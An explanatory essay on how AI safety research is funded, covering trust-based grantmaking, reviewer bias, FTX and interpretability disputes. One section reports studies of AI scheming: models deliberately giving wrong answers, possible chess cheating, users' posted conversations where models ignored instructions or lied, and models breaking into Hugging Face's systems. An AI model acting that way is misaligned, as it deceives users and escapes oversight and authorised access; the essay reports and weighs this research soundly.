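Signing the letter was probably safe for most of them. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it. An employee who publicly agrees with her chief executive may be dissenting from government policy or from colleagues who want to move faster, but not from her employer.

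Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8 per cent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its lab DeepMind. Employees may have felt safer signing where the chief executive had signed. Anthropic has also long attracted people who worry about AI risk, and they might have signed wherever they worked.

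On the first day, 267 of the signatories, or 24 per cent, withheld their names. They may have expected trouble from managers, or may have wanted to avoid journalists, online abuse or questions from a future employer. Anonymity lets cautious people add to the total, which makes it easier for others to sign, although outsiders can't check who the anonymous signatories are.

The organisers also chose words that many people could accept. According to Mowshowitz, it helped that the signatories asked for preparation instead of an immediate slowdown, wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause, and didn't spell out the worst dangers. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

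Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought this wording weakened the message. He believed experts disagreed about whether AI had a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90 per cent, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it. He also found the letter's opening line, that a better future "is not guaranteed", far too mild. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was weak but thought the letter was about as strong as it could be without losing important signatories. The protection covers only what the group has said, so an employee who expresses Soares's opinion under her own name does not have it.

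### Telling real penalties from feared ones

Nobody appears to have measured whether people in AI safety lose grants or jobs for criticising others publicly. Coefficient Giving and other large funders could start with their own records. They could match each grantee who had publicly criticised a funder, a lab or a popular agenda with a similar grantee who had not, and compare how often they renewed each group's grants. They would have to match grantees using their ratings from before the criticism, because later ratings might already include a penalty for it.

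Such a comparison could detect a large penalty but would probably miss a small one. If renewal rates fell from 80 per cent to 40 per cent after a criticism, comparing about 20 critics with 20 similar non-critics would usually be enough to detect the fall. Detecting a fall from 80 to 72 per cent, as in the earlier example, would take about 440 of each. AI safety may not have that many grantees who have publicly criticised anyone important. Finding no difference could therefore rule out widespread retaliation, but not a penalty big enough to worry a cautious person.

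An experiment could test Habryka's claim more directly. A funder could ask reviewers to score the same proposal after randomly showing each of them public writing by the applicant that contains no criticism, a measured criticism of a lab, or a blunt one that makes the same argument from the same evidence. If only the blunt version lowered the scores, that would support his view that tone matters more than substance. Reviewers who knew the purpose might behave better than usual, so the funder would need their consent to take part in experiments without telling them which proposals were involved.

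The five-gatekeeper example is a reason to look at several organisations together. If a critic's applications to unrelated funders and employers all began to fail within a few months, while those of similar applicants did not, the gatekeepers would probably be sharing an opinion. If only the organisation she had criticised refused her, her risk would be much closer to what it would be if each gatekeeper judged separately. Making this comparison would require several funders to pool data they now keep private.

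Researchers could survey people about what they would expect to lose by criticising a particular funder or lab, and ask those who had done so what they actually lost. The sample would need to include people who had left the field, since anyone turned down by every funder and employer would probably be among them. If expected losses were far higher than reported ones, funders could reassure people by publishing examples of critics whose grants they had renewed. If the two matched, reassurance would be misleading, and funders would have to change how they treat critics.

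## Whether funding through personal trust picks good work

A field that funds projects through personal trust can back the wrong ones even if nobody in it punishes critics. AI safety's funders may know the people in their own circle better than a stranger would, but people from one small circle may also make the same mistakes.

### What funders gain from trust

Trust saves time because a grantmaker who has worked with a researcher may need only an afternoon to decide on her proposal, whereas government science agencies often take six months or more. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may feel that people "can't be standing around writing" papers. Someone with that view would be unlikely to want to wait half a year for a grant, and by then the model the researcher planned to study might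 be out of date.

Personal trust also makes vetting faster. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,000 hours a year to check applicants, and needs 20 hours for a stranger but four for someone she knows. She can check 50 strangers or 250 acquaintances. If money would otherwise go unspent, the faster method may do more good even if it picks slightly worse projects.

People who know an applicant know things that an application form doesn't show, such as whether she reports results that embarrass her. This knowledge matters most for new projects, which have no record to examine.

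Funders who relied on personal trust paid for work that universities had dismissed. In 2003 Nick Bostrom published his thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for AI safety at Berkeley. Many academics were still suspicious of the subject after that, and Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". An academic panel would probably have rejected most alignment proposals in 2015. The funders who ignored academic opinion helped to build a subject that computer science students now compete to study.

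This is the best evidence that funding through personal trust picks good work, because the insiders saw the importance of a problem that most experts had overlooked. But it is only one success, and to know how often insiders are right, we would also need to count the unpopular ideas they funded that were bad.

### What trust can miss

Funders who read the same forums and learned from the same mentors as their advisers are likely to overrate the same ideas. They may not notice, because their advisers agree with them. They also can't see what they lost by overlooking an outsider, since a project that never received money has no results to compare with those of funded projects.

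Insiders may also fund work that others have already done. Transformer reported that some researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignored mainstream academic venues and so kept reinventing existing methods. A funder who knows only the newcomers' circle may not recognise the older methods either.

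Outsiders could catch such mistakes by checking the work, but they may rarely do so. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With so few papers in the sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as about 28 per cent. One person did all the scoring, and without a matching sample of other AI papers, we can't tell whether alignment research does worse on this than other AI research. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations seriously.

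Navaie proposes that funders score research on eight principles, one of which is that any major safety claim should have at least one independent, hostile replication. A funder could pay for this replication as part of a grant. If a grantmaker had been too generous to a friend, it would then matter less, because someone else would test the friend's results.

### Comparing insiders and outsiders

A simple model shows when a funder should prefer less knowledgeable reviewers. Suppose each reviewer scores a project, and the score differs from the project's true value by some error. The variance of these errors, meaning their average squared size, is 1 for insiders and 2 for outsiders, because outsiders know less about the field and its people.

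Insiders' errors have a correlation of 0.6, so when one insider overrates a project, the others tend to overrate it too. Outsiders' errors are independent, so one outsider's mistake reveals nothing about another's. If n reviewers each have variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation r, the variance of their average score is:

v × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

For five insiders this is 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 5, or 0.68. For five outsiders it is 2 × 1 ÷ 5, or 0.40. The last column of this table shows a panel with one insider, assuming that her errors are unrelated to the outsiders':

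| Reviewers | All insiders | All outsiders | One insider, the rest outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

If a funder can use only one or two reviewers of the same kind, insiders are the better choice. With three, outsiders do slightly better, and with five they do much better. Averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones, so even a hundred insiders could not bring the variance below 0.6. The mixed panel beats both at every size above one. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund round that Mowshowitz described, one person usually did the checking, so a second opinion from outside the circle would have been an easy improvement.

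The most important assumption is that outsiders make independent errors. If their errors had a correlation of just 0.3, perhaps because they all trained in similar departments, a panel of five outsiders would have a variance of 0.88, and outsiders would never beat an equally large panel of insiders. Individual accuracy matters less. If each outsider's variance were 3 instead of 2 but their errors stayed independent, five outsiders would still do better than five insiders, with a variance of 0.60 against 0.68. For a funder choosing outside reviewers, whether they all think alike therefore matters more than how much each one knows about AI safety.

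The insiders' correlation also matters. If it were 0.2, outsiders would need a panel of seven to do better. Nobody has measured either correlation for AI safety, so the table illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show whether insiders or outsiders would judge better in this field. The model also covers only projects that reach the reviewers, so better averaging doesn't help a researcher whom no funder has invited to apply.

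### Studies of reviewers in other sciences

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2017) asked whether experts judge work close to their own more accurately or more generously. She studied about 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH panels have permanent and temporary members, and the permanent ones have more influence. Li compared applicants whose work was cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members. She judged the quality of proposals, including rejected ones, from later publications and citations.

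Reviewers favoured applicants in their own area, but they were also better at telling good proposals from bad ones there. The extra knowledge slightly outweighed the bias, and Li estimated that removing these reviewers would have lowered the quality of the research NIH funded by about 2 to 3 per cent. This supports the model's assumption that insiders know more, and it suggests that strict recusal rules can do harm. But these reviewers were experts in the applicants' subject and were not necessarily their friends or housemates.

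Personal ties had a less defensible effect in Sweden. In *Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review*, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold (1997) analyzed reviewers' scores for 114 applicants for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council. Among applicants with similar publication records, those with ties to a committee member, such as a former supervisor, received higher scores for scientific competence. The difference was equivalent to roughly three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*. Committee members did not score applicants they had ties to, so the bonus came from their colleagues. Being male raised scores by almost as much as having a tie.

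This was a single funding round with 20 winners. When Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the analysis on the council's 2004 applications, women no longer scored lower, but applicants with ties to reviewers still had an advantage of about 15 per cent. A recusal rule like Coefficient Giving's would therefore not remove all favouritism, because the remaining reviewers may know whose student an applicant is.

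Outside reviewers have faults too. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 142 researchers to evaluate 150 medical research proposals, producing 2,130 evaluations. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals on subjects close to their own. The second finding seems to contradict Li, possibly because these reviewers did not know who had written the proposals. Experts may see more flaws in work they understand well, but forgive them when they recognise the applicant's name.

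If the result carries over to AI safety, academic panels would score unusual ideas harshly, as defenders of trust-based funding have long argued. But the study did not track which proposals succeeded, so it can't show that the low scores for novel work were mistaken.

Trust can also concentrate money on a few people. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, compared the grants of 12,720 researchers in Québec with their publications. In health and social science, about 20 per cent of the researchers held 80 per cent of the money. The team estimated how output rises with funding and repeated the estimate without outliers, meaning researchers whose unusual figures had a strong effect on the result. From their estimates, doubling a researcher's funding goes with this many more papers:

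| Field | All researchers | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 19% | 32% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 25% | 90% |
| Social sciences | 14% | 56% |

Doubling funding was never associated with twice as many papers, but in the natural sciences and engineering it came close once the team removed the outliers. The number of highly cited papers in that field even rose faster than funding. The loss from concentrating funding is therefore much less certain there than the full sample suggests.

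The outliers included the 20 best-funded researchers in each field. In health they received 27 times as much money as their colleagues and published six times as many papers. In the natural sciences and engineering they received 40 times as much and published five times as many. Mongeon and colleagues found that many of these researchers were deans or heads of department. Such people may put their names on applications because their reputations improve the chances of winning, while their co-applicants do the research.

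The study can't show that moving money to other researchers would have produced more. It also measures individual professors, whereas an AI safety organisation that receives tens of millions of dollars can hire more researchers, so its returns may fall more slowly. A closer comparison would be between one large organisation and several small ones with the same total staff.

### The FTX Future Fund

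In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which tried to give money away through trusted people on a far larger scale. The fund was meant to support work on AI, pandemics and other long-term concerns, and it planned to spend at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion. A handful of staff made grants, ran an open call and gave budgets to more than 100 regrantors.

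By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The Long-Term Future Fund took nine years to give away about a quarter as much. Regranting let a few staff draw on what more than 100 people knew, and many recipients would have been too small or too new for a large foundation. But the staff chose the regrantors, so many of them probably shared the same contacts and opinions.

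The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some grantees had left jobs or hired people because the fund had promised them money. Others had already received money and didn't know whether they could spend it, because FTX's administrators could demand it back for the company's customers. The Alignment Research Center said it would return $1.25 million, and Effective Ventures later agreed to repay $26.8 million. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help, which left some of them depending on the one large funder that remained.

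The collapse is not evidence of whether the regrantors chose well, because the money disappeared before most projects could produce results. The failure was in judging the donor. Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist with friends and admirers throughout the movement, and grantees had reason to think that people they trusted had checked him. Professional investors outside the movement, such as Sequoia Capital, also believed in him, so insularity does not fully explain the mistake, though it does explain why one company's bankruptcy hurt so many AI safety projects at once.

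### Scheming and the search for ape language

Grantmakers who trust the same researchers may also come to trust the same results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) raised this concern. The paper, written at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming AI with 1970s studies of ape language.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, whom they raised like a child. She learned to use 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Other teams reported similar results. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded and counted every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's most famous long "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange. Funding for the research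 collapsed after Terrace published.

Summerfield and colleagues argued that studies of scheming often relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and clear theories, and described models as if they had human intentions. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects, and the models did, which may show only that models follow instructions. In another, researchers counted some unexpected chess moves as attempts to cheat, although the model might simply have played badly.

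The critics also pointed out that the papers' authors overlap. This doesn't make a result wrong, but it means that several papers may contain the same error. As far as the critics could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed had passed formal peer review. They wanted stricter methods because they took the danger seriously, and they noted that some papers already had good controls.

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and accepted much of it. He agreed that claims about how likely a model is to misbehave need careful controls, but argued that a single failure can be enough when the aim is to find holes in a company's safety training. He also defended words such as "pretending", arguing that the papers would be hard to follow without them and that a model can play a character that has goals. He thought the papers had stated clearly that their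 scenarios were artificial.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to answer the critique with better data. In *Scheming in the wild*, they accepted that laboratory tests may not reflect ordinary use, so they searched posts on X for users' conversations with AI systems. From more than 183,420 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that involved scheming or related behaviour, such as ignoring direct instructions or lying to users. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold.

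These incidents are harder to dismiss as products of an artificial test, but people choose which conversations to post, and the number of people using AI agents may also have grown. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also counted behaviour that was misaligned or covert but not both, so not all 698 incidents were scheming in the strict sense. They found no catastrophic cases. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which makes it even harder to treat the danger as one community's invention, although a break-in does not necessarily involve a covert plan.

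The insiders were therefore probably right that the problem deserved money, and the critics that some of the evidence was weak. The critics worked for a government institute and did not need grants from the field's donors, which may have made it easier for them to publish. But Terrace was an insider who had hoped Nim would learn to talk, and he changed his mind because he counted everything. Funders can encourage such self-correction by paying researchers to design tests that could prove them wrong.

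### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Dan Hendrycks blamed Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them for the surge in mechanistic interpretability, in effect claiming that a trusted circle had sent too many people in one direction. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. That growth in headcount doesn't show how much of AI safety's money the researchers received or what they would have worked on otherwise, so both sides are arguing about whether the investment was too large without a good measure of its size.

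In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that years of work on mechanistic interpretability had failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave because the approach rests on a flawed assumption. Hendrycks had also co-written research on a rival approach, which studies broad patterns in a model's activity instead of the model's small parts. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic employs some of the field's leading researchers, called the attempt to understand what models are thinking a task of overriding importance, and hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written for a meeting that Anthropic helped to organise, Potts (2025) wrote that the field's successes were growing quickly even though many people dismissed the work.

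Google DeepMind's change of course is more informative because it went against the researchers' own earlier hopes. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote on the AI Frontiers website (2025) that DeepMind researchers had given lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into simpler parts. In the newsletter edition, they wrote that DeepMind had given lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The website version fits later events better, since the team was still working on interpretability that December. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by then the team had stopped trying to understand models completely and had turned to methods it could test on current ones. One reason was a case at Anthropic where a simple way of adjusting a model's internal activity had worked better than more complex techniques.

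Neel Nanda, who leads the team, helped found the field, and according to Wiblin he now thinks its most ambitious vision is probably dead. This was another case of an insider correcting other insiders, but only after hundreds of people had joined the field. Outside academics might not have stopped the rush sooner. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 that some academics had joined it too: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Universities also follow money and student demand, so outside reviewers' errors may not be fully independent of insiders' errors.

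A funder could test Hendrycks's charge against its own records. If it approved interpretability proposals more often than other proposals with the same quality scores, that would suggest a bias toward the topic. If it approved them at the same rate but received far more of them, the enthusiasm would have come mainly from applicants, although they may have chosen the topic because they expected funders to like it.

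### Whether new money brings new judges

Coefficient Giving's share of the field's philanthropic money is falling, but this makes the field less insular only if the newer funders judge for themselves what to fund. Some of them have few staff, and some donors rely on Coefficient Giving's advice. An Anthropic employee who gives through Coefficient Giving adds money to the field without adding an independent judgement about what to fund.

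In 2026 an adviser to wealthy donors argued that two organisations the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as large. He wanted the coming wealth from AI companies to be used to build rivals of similar size, partly by enlarging existing funds, without shrinking Coefficient Giving. His reasons were that one programme officer's decision can determine whether a grantee survives, and that a scandal at a dominant funder could harm everyone who depends on it, as FTX's did. He had also sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He acknowledged that he could gain from the change because he runs an advisory business and a fund.

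Under the model above, this plan would help less if the second organisation hired its staff from the first, or from the same fellowships and social circles, because their errors would still be correlated. The adviser accepted that new funders might poach grantmakers from old ones, but said that plenty of able people work outside effective altruism, including many aid professionals who had recently lost their jobs. Like the outsiders in the model, they would judge more independently but know less about AI.

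He also discussed the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project gets funded if even the most optimistic one approves it. If each funder independently has a 10 per cent chance of approving such a project, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent with five funders and 79 per cent with 15. Having more funders also helps a good but unusual project that each is equally unlikely to approve. Adding independent funders is therefore most useful where the worst outcome is a wasted grant, and riskier where a project could do serious damage. Funders could share warnings about dangerous projects and still decide on the rest separately, although the more they talk, the more alike their judgements may become.

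Donors can also keep providing the money but have other people choose the projects. Moskovitz now supplies some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, which a different group of recommenders allocates. In 2023 Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures helped fund a programme on safe AI at the US National Science Foundation, which chose the projects through its usual peer review. The UK institute's open call for its Alignment Project reached many institutions that probably have no ties to Berkeley. Academic review is slower than trust-based funding, and if Boudreau and Guinan's result applies here, it will undervalue the strangest ideas. It would therefore work better alongside trust-based funding than as a replacement.

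A funder could measure how much its judges differ by having two of its own staff and two outside researchers independently score the same 100 proposals. If the staff agreed closely, they might share the same errors, or they might both be right. To tell the difference, the funder would have to support some projects that only the staff liked and some that only the outsiders liked, then ask people who didn't know which were which to judge the results a few years later.
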